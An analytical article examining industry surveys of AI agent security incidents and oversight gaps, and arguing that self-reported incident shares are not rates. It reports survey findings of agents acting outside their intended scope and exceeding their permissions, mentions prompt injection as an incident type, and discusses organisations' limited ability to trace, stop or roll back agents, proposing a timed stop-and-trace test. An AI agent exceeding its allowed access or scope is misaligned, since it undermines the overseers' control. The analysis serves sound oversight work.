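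Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they use, reported in November 2025 that 82% of organisations had seen unexpected behaviour from agents. Its next report found that 88% had had a security incident, based on responses from 919 executives and practitioners, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) adds that these incidents were "confirmed or suspected" and that the respondents' organisations were actively deploying agents.

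Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry analyst firm, conducted the survey reported in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). Cequence sells protection for applications and agents. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* gives the sample size as 202. The technology news outlet VentureBeat describes its own survey in *The agent security gap*.

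| Sponsor | When | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Published August 2025 | 200 North American security leaders | Confirmed or suspected cyber incident caused by AI or AI agents, six months | 50% | Security Boulevard |
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | 164 heads of security, heads of data and security leaders | Security incident related to AI agents, no period | 19.5% | NeuralTrust |
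| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an AI agent, twelve months | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Zenity | As above | As above | Agents exceed their intended permissions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | AI agent-related incident, twelve months | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance |
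| Gravitee | Published by February 2026 | 919 executives and practitioners | Confirmed or suspected security incident, twelve months | 88% | OODA Loop |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 organisations with over 100 employees | Confirmed incident or near miss, twelve months | 54% | VentureBeat |
| AvePoint | Published June 2026 | 750 IT leaders | Agent-related security breach, twelve months | 88.4% | Enterprise DNA |
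| Cequence | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Agent action outside its intended scope | 65% | Cequence Security |
| Salt Security | 2026 | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Confirmed or suspected action that was not intended, expected or authorised, twelve months | 49.8% | ITPro |

Two larger surveys also produced high figures. In Illumio's survey of 1,100 respondents, about three in four reported an incident. In IBM's survey of 3,221, 80% said an AI incident had reached senior leaders, though that figure covers AI in general, not just agents.

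NeuralTrust prints its question in full: "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a security incident and how far back to look. The press releases and articles on the other surveys paraphrase the question, and the paraphrases don't always match. The Alliance's press release on the Token Security survey refers to incidents related to AI agents. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) also includes incidents related to an "autonomous workflow", which could cover the conventional invoice program even though it has no model.

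### Two totals that include near misses

VentureBeat reports that, in a sample of 107 enterprises, 18% (about 19) had a confirmed AI agent incident and another 36% had only a near miss. Its headline figure of 54% counts both as incidents. A further 42% reported neither, and the few remaining enterprises either had no agents in production or didn't track such events.

The finance manager who cancelled the fraudulent transfer would be among the 36%. VentureBeat takes the near misses as a warning because the organisations caught the problems late. But near misses are also evidence that someone could still stop the agent. If better alerts turn three of a company's confirmed incidents into near misses, the 54% doesn't change, because it counts both.

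VentureBeat's result also depends on the size of the organisations surveyed. The combined share was 49% among organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 63% among larger ones. Two-thirds of respondents came from the smaller organisations, so a survey of only the larger ones might have produced a headline figure nine points higher.

VentureBeat also found that incidents and near misses were more common where agents shared credentials. Of the 74 organisations with some sharing, 47 (64%) reported an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of the 22 (41%) where every agent had its own identity. Separate identities may prevent incidents, but organisations that set them up may also be more careful in other ways. VentureBeat calls the relationship an association, and 22 organisations are too few to support a stronger claim.

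EMA's 65% is also a combined figure. Cequence Security states that 65% of the organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, "including 29% with measurable business impact", and that "another 36%" caught a near miss. The 29% and 36% add up to 65%, so both must be shares of the whole sample, or about 59 and 72 of the 202 organisations.

Some press coverage misreported the 29% figure. TechFinitive reports the 65% and continues, "Of those, 29% resulted in measurable business impact". That would be 19% of all organisations, but EMA found 29%. The headline *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) is accurate because it mentions only the action, not harm.

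EMA's two categories also have no obvious place for an out-of-scope action that nobody caught but that did no damage. If an unchecked payment goes to a supplier's genuine new account, for example, a respondent could call it a near miss or leave it out. Such cases may be common, since most changes of bank details are presumably genuine.

### NeuralTrust's 32 organisations

NeuralTrust's 19.5% is 32 of 164 respondents. Many of the others had little opportunity for an incident. When asked about adoption, 46% of respondents said they had not started with agents, 40% were running pilots, 10% had agents in production and 4% were expanding them across several departments.

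An organisation without agents can still have an incident with one, for instance if an employee runs an agent that the security team doesn't know about. But most such incidents should occur where agents are in use. If all 32 did, the share among organisations that had at least started a pilot would be

32 ÷ (164 × 0.54) = 36%

That is almost double the published figure, without a single additional incident.

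Only 14% of respondents, about 23 organisations, had got past the pilot stage. So at least nine of the 32 incidents came from organisations that were still testing agents or said they had none. Pilots can cause incidents, particularly if someone connects them to real data. Or some respondents may have counted problems with chatbots. In the same survey, 70% had deployed language models for internal productivity and 19% had deployed agents for internal workflows.

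The report's executive summary tells a different story about adoption. It puts the share of enterprises that "have implemented or are scaling AI agents" at 72%, but the adoption question gives 14%, or 54% if one includes pilots. A regional table makes matters worse. There, 74% of North American and 68% of European respondents are piloting or scaling agents. North Americans made up 43% of the sample and Europeans 36%, so these two groups alone would account for

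0.43 × 74% + 0.36 × 68% = 56%

of all respondents. That is more than 54% before anyone from Asia, Latin America, the Middle East or Africa is added, so the regional table and the adoption question can't both be right.

The 72% falls between the two regional figures, which suggests somebody calculated it from the same numbers and described pilots as implementation. If 72% had at least a pilot, the share of them reporting an incident would be 27% instead of 36%.

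NeuralTrust's breakdown by type of incident has a similar problem. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, is the most common type at 68%, followed by leaks of sensitive data at 61%. The chart's source line gives 164 respondents, but 68% of 164 is about 112 organisations, and only 32 had reported any incident. The percentages make more sense as shares of those 32, although 61% doesn't match a whole number of organisations, since 19 would be 59% and 20 would be 62.5%. It is therefore unclear how many respondents answered this question.

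### Did every incident do damage?

In the Token Security survey, 65% of 418 respondents, or about 272, reported an incident. All of those who did also reported business impact, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026).

It is hard to believe that all 272 affected organisations in Token Security's survey suffered material impact if respondents used the word "incident" as broadly as those in the other surveys did. In EMA's survey, more than half of the organisations with an out-of-scope action had only a near miss. At that rate, about 150 of Token Security's 272 would have had no damage to report. Even if only one affected organisation in a hundred escaped material impact, the chance of finding none of them in a random group of 272 would be 0.99²⁷², or about 6%. If one in twenty escaped, the chance would be less than one in a million.

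Token Security puts "no material impact" in quotation marks and says nobody chose it, which suggests that the questionnaire offered it as an answer. Only the questionnaire could prove this. If the answer wasn't offered, that could explain why nobody reported it.

Respondents may instead have counted only harmful events as incidents. The sponsor of the Cloud Security Alliance survey supports this reading, saying the 65% is "Not a near miss" but "An actual incident". In that case, the fair comparison is with VentureBeat's 18% and EMA's 29%, and the survey's share of organisations with a harmful event is two to four times as high.

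The list of impacts points to a third explanation. The Paypers, a news site on payments, makes clear that these percentages refer to organisations that had an incident:

- data exposure or mishandling of sensitive data (61%)
- disruption to business operations (43%)
- incorrect or unintended actions inside business processes (41%)
- direct or indirect financial costs (35%)
- delays to customer-facing or internal services (31%)

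The item "incorrect or unintended actions" describes what the agent did, while the other items describe the effect on the company. A manager whose agent paid the right supplier without waiting for the phone call could tick it even though the company lost nothing. With that item available, hardly anyone would need to tick "no material impact". This seems the most likely explanation, but testing it would require knowing how many respondents ticked only "incorrect or unintended actions".

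The survey's speed may also have affected the answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action* invites people to take a survey on how organisations create and retire agents, discover unknown ones and set limits for them. The invitation names no sponsor, but it is probably for the Token Security survey, which covers the same subjects. It gives the length as about 29 questions and five minutes. At about ten seconds per question, few people would look up an old incident or ask a colleague whether it did any damage.

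In a later article on the Cloud Security Alliance survey, the sponsor claimed that one in three enterprises is reporting financial losses from agent incidents and that six in ten are experiencing data exposure. Those figures are shares of organisations with an incident, so this is the reverse of the press mistake about EMA. Among all respondents, 23% reported financial costs (35% of 65%) and 40% reported data exposure (61% of 65%).

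### Sorting the figures by what they count

Sponsors and headline writers call nearly all of these results "incidents", but they count different things.

| What counts | Surveys and shares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected or unintended behaviour | SailPoint 80%, Gravitee (2025) 82% | 80–82% |
| Out-of-scope action | Salt Security 49.8%, Zenity 53%, EMA 65% | 50–65% |
| Suspected incident or near miss as well as confirmed ones | 1Password 50%, VentureBeat 54%, Gravitee (2026) 88% | 50–88% |
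| Incident or breach, with no further qualification | NeuralTrust 19.5%, Zenity 47%, Token Security 65%, AvePoint 88.4% | 19.5–88% |
| Confirmed incident, or action with measurable harm | VentureBeat 18%, EMA 29% | 18–29% |
| AI incident that reached senior leaders | IBM 80% | – |

Salt Security's result could also go in the third row, since it covers both confirmed and suspected actions. Zenity's 53% should be read with more caution than the table suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access, such as a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one to request a quote. The 53% are respondents who said their agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% chose "never". The Alliance doesn't explain the remaining 39%,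 who may have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know".

Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, nonetheless says violations are routine for nine in ten organisations. He is counting everyone who didn't answer "never" as having routine violations. The share with any scope violation could be anywhere from 53% to 92%, depending on the missing answers. At 92%, the out-of-scope row would run from 50% to 92% instead of 50% to 65%.

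IBM's figure doesn't fit the expected order either. Within a single survey, the share reporting an incident escalated to senior leaders can't exceed the share reporting any incident. IBM's figure counts escalated incidents, yet it is higher than most of the others because it covers all kinds of AI, and perhaps because its respondents' companies escalate AI problems readily. It is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their scope.

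In the first five rows, roughly as expected, surveys that count any surprise have high shares, while the two counts limited to confirmed or harmful events are among the three lowest, along with NeuralTrust's 19.5%. Differences between the rows account for about half of the variance in the 14 figures, which average 56%. But randomly sorting the figures into five rows of the same sizes would account for about 31% on average, so the grouping explains less than that half suggests. The 14 figures are also not independent, since VentureBeat, EMA and Zenity each appear twice.

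Comparing answers from the same people is a cleaner test because the sample and date stay the same. Leaving out near misses lowers VentureBeat's figure from 54% to 18% and EMA's from 65% to 29%. Each drop is 36 points, about half the gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table. A reader who knows only that a survey found "incidents" could misjudge how many organisations had a confirmed or harmful one by a factor of two or three.

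Most of the unexplained half comes from one row. NeuralTrust, Zenity, Token Security and AvePoint all counted an incident or breach, yet their results are up to 69 percentage points apart. AvePoint's result, which concerns breaches, is the highest of the four, even though "breach" should produce a lower share than "incident" because people often reserve it for cases in which someone obtained data or access they shouldn't have had. NeuralTrust uses both words for its 19.5%, although it asked about incidents.

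### What the grouping leaves unexplained

Some of the remaining spread arises because some surveys counted organisations without agents. NeuralTrust included many of these, while Gravitee's respondents were all at organisations deploying agents. Salt Security's sample falls in between, with 86% of respondents' organisations using at least one agent, according to ITPro. If every unauthorised action happened at one of those organisations, Salt Security's 49.8% becomes about 58%. The same correction raises NeuralTrust's share to 36% at most, still far below AvePoint's.

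The number of agents matters too. An organisation counts as affected after one incident, however many agents it runs. If each agent has an independent chance p of causing an incident in a year, an organisation with n agents has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one incident is 10% for an organisation with 10 agents, 63% for one with 100 and 95% for one with 300. The share of organisations reporting an incident could therefore be low in one survey and high in another, even if the agents were equally reliable. Real incidents aren't independent, because agents at the same company often share a model, credentials and mistakes in their permissions, but more agents still mean more opportunities for an incident. Sixty per cent of Salt's respondents run more than ten agents, whereas nearly half of NeuralTrust's had not begun adopting them.

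Differences in date explain some of the spread, but perhaps not much. The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are the best comparison, because both asked IT and security professionals about the previous twelve months. The share reporting an incident rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 65% in January 2026, although the two twelve-month periods mostly overlap. If the increase were real, and no organisation's earlier incident had dropped out of the period, about a third of those without an incident in autumn would have had their first within two to four months. Adoption was growing quickly, so this is possible, but a different mix of respondents, or the addition of autonomous workflows to the question, seems at least as likely an explanation.

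Some respondents to AvePoint's survey may not distinguish agents from other AI. Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% had a security breach related to agents in the past year and 89.5% had one related to generative AI more broadly, a difference of about eight organisations in a sample of 750. Agents are built on generative AI, so most agent breaches should count in both figures. But generative AI also includes chatbots, where employees might paste confidential data, and one would expect many organisations to have had a problem with a chatbot and none with an agent. Either almost all of these organisations had both kinds of problem, or many respondents had the same event in mind for both questions.

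DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), from November 2026, reports a lower figure from Gravitee, whose research had put the share at 88% at the start of the year. Gravitee sells agent governance software and has little reason to want a lower number, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the fall. If both surveys had asked similar organisations the same question, more than a third of all adopters would have stopped having incidents in under a year, even as the use of agents spread and OpenAI's disclosures made managers more alert to failures. A narrower question or a different group of respondents could explain the fall without any change in how the agents behaved.

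## What surveys say about seeing, tracing and stopping agents

Some surveys ask about oversight gaps rather than incidents. They ask whether an organisation knows which agents it has and whether it could trace, stop or undo their actions. These questions can identify the finance department whose agent paid 3,000 invoices correctly with no safeguards, even though it would truthfully report no incidents.

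### Answers that combine several abilities

A survey for the IT consultancy Avanade, reported in November 2026, comes closest to asking about loss of control. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 25% of those that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported "loss of visibility, control or agent permissions".

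A respondent could give that answer for three reasons. The finance manager has lost visibility if she can no longer see what the invoice agent does, and control if she can see it but can't stop it. "Loss of agent permissions" probably means that the company no longer knows what its agents are allowed to access, but it could also mean that agents lost access they needed, which would delay invoices without endangering anyone.

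The word "loss" also excludes companies that never had oversight, for example because they never logged their agents' actions. This may be one reason 25% is lower than most of the figures for specific gaps below. Another possible reason is that the respondents were managers describing their own teams, and a security department might know of problems that they don't.

The 25% also applies only to respondents that had moved fast, not to all 3,600. Help Net Security doesn't give their number, but if they made up half the sample, the 25% would be 450 people, or one respondent in eight. The survey covered five categories of AI, from chatbots to process automation, so some respondents may not have had agents in mind. Responsibility may also be unclear from the start, since 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision.

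The consultancy Deloitte asked 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries a similarly broad question. All were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme, and 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. A company with a complete audit trail but only weekly monitoring could reasonably answer either way. Some of the other 79% may have little to govern yet, since about a quarter of respondents don't expect even moderate use of agents by 2027.

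### Knowing which agents exist

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had found an unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. These agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Many would never have passed through a purchasing department. The Alliance notes that an agent may arrive as a plug-in, or as a feature that someone switches on in software the company already has.

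The 82% figure includes automated workflows as well as agents. It records discoveries, so it doesn't show how many unknown agents remain.

In EMA's survey of 202 leaders, 47% currently lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated, centralised inventory, 18% kept one by hand, and 28.2% had only partial visibility. The 47% therefore includes about 36 organisations with a manual list, which could be reliable for five agents but is unlikely to be for a thousand.

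An automated inventory can also be incomplete, because it finds agents only where it searches. It may miss an agent that an employee connects to company email through a personal account. The 53% is best read as the share of organisations with an inventory system, some of which may not know about all their agents.

### Tracing what an agent did

Only 12.5% of Salt Security's respondents could consistently trace an agent's full path, from instruction through tools to outcome, across all their agents. For the bearings payment, that path runs from the department's standing instruction through the email, the order and the changed account number to the bank transfer. A company fails this standard if its logs omit the email, or if they are complete for only nine in ten of its agents.

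EMA asked whether an organisation could easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, and 46% could not. The 54% that could is more than four times Salt's share. Both figures could be right, since the record EMA asked about needn't include the instruction that led to each action.

Salt also asked how long it would take to determine every action a specific agent took the day before. Of the respondents, 15.7% said minutes, while 64.5% said hours or days of manual work. EMA asked a similar question, and part of the gap between Salt's 15.7% and EMA's 54% may come from people who consider a few hours' work easy. Another small part comes from the roughly 14% of Salt's respondents whose organisations had no agents. If none of them claimed to be able to trace a full path, the 12.5% who did make up 14.5% of respondents whose organisations had agents.

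A record is of little use if it names the wrong actor. In a survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, 68% of organisations couldn't accurately tell agents' activity from people's, according to ITPro. EMA's respondents seem better prepared. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 54.5% require a unique identity for every agent and enforce the rule. Only 3% said their agents share or inherit credentials, compared with 43% who reported shared or generic accounts in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 professionals. But another 32.2% of EMA's respondents have a rule that they don't consistently enforce, and some of their agents probably share logins too.

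### Authorising each action

EMA found that 34.2% of organisations evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. According to TechInformed, another 38% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions. Under standing permissions, the invoice agent can change any supplier's bank account at any time because somebody once gave it write access. A check at the moment of action could test whether the agent may change this supplier's account for this invoice, and block the change unless someone has recorded a phone call to the supplier.

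The question is easy to misunderstand, because an ordinary database already checks an account's permissions every time it receives a change. A respondent whose company has only standing permissions could truthfully say that the company evaluates authorisation at the moment of action. If some respondents answered this way, fewer than 34.2% have the kind of check that would stop the fraud.

### Stopping an agent

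In Salt Security's survey, 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly in production. Most of the others could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application down. EMA asked how an organisation would detect and contain an out-of-scope action:

- 32.2% could do so within minutes using automated mechanisms
- 54.5% needed hours and manual steps
- 8% would notice at a scheduled review
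- 4% would know only after measurable impact

Each answer combines how quickly an organisation can stop an agent with the method it uses, so a company where an employee can revoke an agent's password within two minutes doesn't clearly fit any of them. The answers also leave out how quickly the agent can do irreversible harm. A department in the 54.5% group may be better protected than one in the 32.2% group if the first holds new payments overnight and the second sends them at once.

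Some of EMA's respondents were probably guessing. The survey's four answers add up to about 99%, so almost nobody answered "don't know", if the questionnaire offered it. In ISACA's poll, more than half of the auditors and governance professionals couldn't say how quickly they could halt an AI system. Security leaders may be better informed than auditors, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them had timed themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity gives some support to the slower answers, as organisations that had had an incident with an agent took hours or even days to detect it and respond.

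### Undoing actions and retiring agents

Rubrik, which sells data backup and software for undoing agents' mistakes, has supported two surveys that cover recovery. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) summarises the first, of 804 executives at vice-president level or above, from companies with revenues of at least $500 million and agents in live use. Thirty per cent had robust, fully tested ways to roll back harmful actions, and 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover all agents or types of incident. Although 95% had targets for recovery time, nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined. Ninety-eight per cent reported incidents, a higher share than in any survey in the previous section.

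Rubrik Zero Labs, the company's research unit, conducted the second survey, of 1,625 IT and security leaders. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 88% couldn't roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems. That 88% would include a company that can undo an agent's changes, but only by taking its order system offline for an hour to restore yesterday's records. Rubrik Zero Labs' *エージェントの現状* (2026), the Japanese edition of the report, therefore overstates this finding when its summary claims that almost no leaders have the "undo" function they need.

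Neither survey separates actions inside the company from actions outside it, such as payments, so a company that reports fully tested rollback could still be unable to reverse its agent's most expensive mistake.

More than 80% of respondents in the second survey also said that overseeing agents manually takes more work than the agents save. If that were literally true, most of these organisations would do better to switch their agents off. Respondents may have been expressing frustration with supervision rather than comparing hours spent with hours saved, and some of their other answers may be equally imprecise.

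An agent that nobody retires keeps its access. If the manufacturer replaces its invoice agent but doesn't revoke the old one's login, the old agent can still write to supplier records after everyone has stopped watching it. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security found that 21% of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. Oversight of agents still in use is more common, with 68% of organisations reviewing permissions and 59% clearly documenting an agent's purpose. Organisations without a formal process may still retire their agents. A small company, for example, may have one careful administrator who deletes old accounts.

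According to TechInformed, EMA's survey asked what had happened to most of the agent pilots that didn't reach production. Nineteen per cent of respondents said these had been paused indefinitely, and 12% said discontinued or abandoned. The combined 31% is therefore a share of organisations, although Cequence Security states it as a share of agent pilots. EMA adds that many of these pilots kept their credentials, but the press accounts give no number.

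### Confidence and ability

Surveys report much higher figures when they ask about visibility in general than when they ask about every agent or every action. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers for the identity-software company Okta, reports the highest figure. SailPoint's 2025 survey, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025), gives one of the middle figures.

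| What respondents said they had | Share | Sponsor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their visibility into AI tools | 90% | Okta | Okta |
| Visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% | Illumio | Help Net Security |
| Strong observability | 80% | Rubrik | Rubrik Zero Labs |
| High confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% | Token Security | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Ability to track and audit all data agents use or share | 52% | SailPoint | Help Net Security |
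| Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio | Help Net Security |
| Full visibility into their agents | About 33% | Rubrik | Economist Enterprise |
| Full visibility into their agents | 23% | Rubrik | IDM |
| Ability to trace every agent's full path consistently | 12.5% | Salt Security | Salt Security |

The gap between Illumio's two figures, which come from the same 1,100 people, is weak evidence of overconfidence, although sponsors usually interpret such gaps that way. A company can know that its invoice agent reads the mailbox and writes to supplier records without keeping a record of every change. At least 35% of respondents claimed general visibility but not a complete audit. These respondents acknowledged the weakness, and both of their answers may be accurate.

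Rubrik's own respondents answered similarly: 80% claimed strong observability, but only 23% claimed full visibility. According to the report, even the 23% is probably too high. But a company that can account for 19 of its 20 agents still lacks full visibility. Kavitha Mariappan, Rubrik's chief transformation officer, therefore overstated the first survey's finding when she described the two-thirds without full visibility as companies that "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago".

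The evidence of overconfidence is stronger in EMA's survey because two of its questions cover nearly the same thing. 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave new agents just the access their task required (least privilege). Overconfidence may not explain the whole gap, because "somewhat confident" admits some doubt, and the 38% who grant broad access and review it periodically may remove what an agent turns out not to need.

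That leaves about 29% who, going by Cequence Security's description of the answers, grant broad access and rarely or never review it. Only 6% of the sample lacked confidence. Even if all of them belonged to this group,

29% − 6% = 23%

of the sample, or about 47 organisations, were at least somewhat confident without having taken either precaution. These organisations have little basis for their confidence. The true number may be higher, since some periodic reviews are surely superficial, but 23% is as much as the published figures establish.

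In the survey of 418 people for Token Security, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents and 82% had found unknown agents, so at least half must have given both answers. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this "misplaced confidence", but also suggests that an organisation may have operational visibility, meaning a reasonable idea of what is running, without the assurance that it has identified every agent and brought it under control. A respondent thinking only of operational visibility could be highly confident even after finding a few unknown agents.

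Discovery can also be a sign that detection works. Suppose two manufacturers each have ten unknown agents. One searches its network, finds eight and registers them or shuts them down, while the other doesn't search. The first reports finding unknown agents and has two left, while the second reports none and still has ten. The first also has some reason to be confident when it answers the survey. It would help to know how each agent was found, since discovery in a routine search is reassuring, unlike discovery after a data leak.

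Okta compares its surveyed executives' 90% confidence in visibility with the 52% of workers who had used an AI tool without approval. The comparison suggests that executives who think they can see every tool are mistaken, but it can't show how many agents they are missing. The executives and workers weren't matched by company, the tools included chatbots, and a worker needed only one unapproved use, at any time, to be counted in the 52%. Almost any company with hundreds of staff would have at least one such worker.

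Results also depend on the answer scale and on who is asked. In Okta's survey, 96% of executives were confident that their identity and access systems, which control logins and permissions, could secure software accounts such as those of agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey with the identity company Strata, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that such systems could manage agents' identities effectively, but another 35% were moderately confident and 29% slightly confident. Counting everyone with at least some confidence gives 82%, which narrows the gap between the surveys from 78 points to 14.

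Executives may also know less than the people who do the work. SailPoint found that IT was the best informed about which data agents could reach, at 71%, compared with 47% for compliance, 39% for legal and 34% for executives. Executives' survey answers can therefore depend more on how reassuring their staff's reports are than on what the staff can do.

### Are these questions sounder than incident counts?

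Survey questions about current controls are, in one respect, easier to answer accurately than questions about past incidents. A respondent who says her company has a formal process for retiring agents doesn't have to remember the past year, decide whether a near miss was an incident, or have noticed an event that left no trace. She is describing something that exists now, and a colleague could check her answer by asking to see the document.

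Few people check anything while filling in an online questionnaire, and many questions leave respondents to judge what counts as "easily", "consistently" or "reliable". They can't vouch for "all agents" unless they know about all of them. Questions about stopping an agent are hypothetical for companies that have never had to do it. In EMA's sample, 46% were scaling agents across departments and 31% were moving prototypes into production, so roughly a quarter had reached neither stage.

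The survey questions that require the least judgement deserve the most weight, such as whether a company enforces separate identities for agents, keeps an automated inventory of them or has a written process for retiring them. Estimates of how long something would take deserve less weight, and ratings of general confidence deserve the least. Even the best answers come from the same kinds of sample as the incident figures, and from surveys sponsored by companies that sell the capabilities respondents lack. The answers also don't show how often these gaps lead to harm.

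### A timed test

An organisation can replace much of this opinion with a measurement by timing how long it takes to stop a chosen agent and to reconstruct what that agent did the previous day.

1. Someone outside the team that runs the agents picks one at random. If she draws on login records and bills for AI models as well as the official inventory, unknown agents can come up too.
2. She gives the agent a few harmless tasks whose results she knows, such as a dummy invoice, without telling the team.
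3. The next day, at an unannounced time, she asks the team to stop the agent. The first clock runs until its credentials no longer work, its scheduled runs don't start and its queued payments don't leave.
4. She then asks for everything the agent did the day before, including the instruction and account behind each action. The second clock runs until she has the list, which she compares with her planted tasks and with records the agent can't alter, such as the bank's list of payments.

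Suppose she makes the first request to the finance department at 10:00. The staff take 25 minutes to find someone who can revoke the agent's login, and they have the last queued payment on hold by 10:40, so the first clock shows 40 minutes. The list arrives at 15:00 with 38 of the agent's 40 actions. It omits two changes to supplier records, which the system logged under a clerk's name. In a survey, the department might well have said it could easily produce a complete record.

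Because the tester raises the alarm herself, the test doesn't measure the time the department would need to notice and judge a problem, so it can't replace planting a false change of bank details. The department should also run the test during a busy hour, since a stop on a quiet morning with the right administrator at her desk will look faster than a stop in a real incident.

A survey firm could ask respondents to run the test on one agent and submit the two times and the share of actions recovered. Fewer organisations would agree to this than to a five-minute questionnaire, and those that agreed would probably be better prepared than the rest.

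## Why self-reported incident figures are not rates

An incident rate divides the number of incidents by the opportunities for one, such as agents, tasks or months of use. Surveys of adopters instead count the organisations where one person knew of at least one event and reported it. A manufacturer with one misdirected payment and a bank with 500 each add one to that count.

The count could still show how many organisations have had at least one incident, if the right people answered and did so correctly. There are several reasons to doubt this, and simple arithmetic shows how much each could change the result.

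### Where error enters

Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), examined surveys of the money people lose to cybercrime. The two Microsoft researchers used a standard formula that splits a survey's total error into three parts:

x − f[r] = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f[r])

Here x is the true average for the whole population, y is the average for the people the survey contacts, and r is the average for those who reply. f[r] is the average of the answers they give. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, each average is a share of organisations.

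In a hypothetical example, 20% of all adopters had an incident last year. A survey firm contacts companies on a security seller's mailing list, where 25% had one. Affected companies are twice as likely to reply as the others, so they make up 40% of the replies. Of every 100 respondents, 8 wrongly say they had no incident and 12 wrongly say they had one, so the published figure is 44%.

20 − 44 = (20 − 25) + (25 − 40) + (40 − 44) = −5 − 15 − 4 = −24 points

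Sampling error accounts for 5 points, non-response error for 15 and response error for 4. All three raise the figure here, but each could also lower it.

Much of Florêncio and Herley's case against cybercrime surveys concerns sums of money and doesn't apply to yes/no questions. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a random sample may contain too few or too many of them. Respondents can also claim losses of any size. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two respondents' answers that would have roughly tripled the estimated cost of identity theft, adding $37.3 billion. By contrast, one respondent's yes/no answer in a survey of 107 organisations changes the result by less than one percentage point.

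Their arguments about who replies and who reports falsely apply to incident questions. Their argument about extreme answers also applies when a survey asks for a number, such as how many agents a company has.

### Who replies

The effect of unequal response rates follows from one fraction:

share in the survey = affected companies that reply ÷ all companies that reply

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 200 had an incident. If 20% of the affected companies and 10% of the others reply to a survey, the survey firm receives 40 replies from affected companies and 80 from the others. It reports 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, although the true share is 20%. If affected companies were instead half as likely to reply as the others, perhaps because their lawyers advised silence, the survey would show 11%.

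Florêncio and Herley think such a bias explains why a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner found about ten times as many victims as estimates that didn't rely on surveys. The bias inflates figures for rare events by the largest factor. If affected companies are twice as likely to reply, the survey figure for a rare event is nearly double the true one, but if half of all companies are affected, the survey shows 67% instead of 50%.

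VentureBeat's June survey gives an idea of how much recruitment could matter. Its percentages imply that 57 of the 107 organisations had an incident or near miss, and that 24 of those planned to adopt or replace agent-security products within 90 days. Only 7 of the other 50 did. So among the 31 organisations about to buy, 77% had been affected, compared with 43% of the remaining 76. A seller that recruited respondents from people shopping for its products could have published 77% without anyone giving a false answer. (The 57 organisations are 53.3% of the sample. The published 54% seems to come from adding two rounded shares, 18% and 36%.)

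Non-response is unlikely to explain the whole spread between surveys. For both NeuralTrust's 19.5% and AvePoint's 88.4% to come from the same population, affected companies' likelihood of replying, relative to other companies', would have to be about 31 times as high in AvePoint's survey as in NeuralTrust's.

### When people wrongly say yes

Response error depends on how many affected organisations say yes (s), how many unaffected ones do (f), and the true share affected (p):

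share saying yes = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 10% of organisations have had an incident, and 80% of those say yes in a survey while 20% of the rest wrongly say yes, the survey figure is 8% + 18% = 26%. More than two-thirds of the yes answers are then wrong. If the true share doubled to 20%, the survey figure would rise only to 32%. With these error rates, the false yes and false no answers cancel out at a true share of 50%, and above that the survey figure is below the true share.

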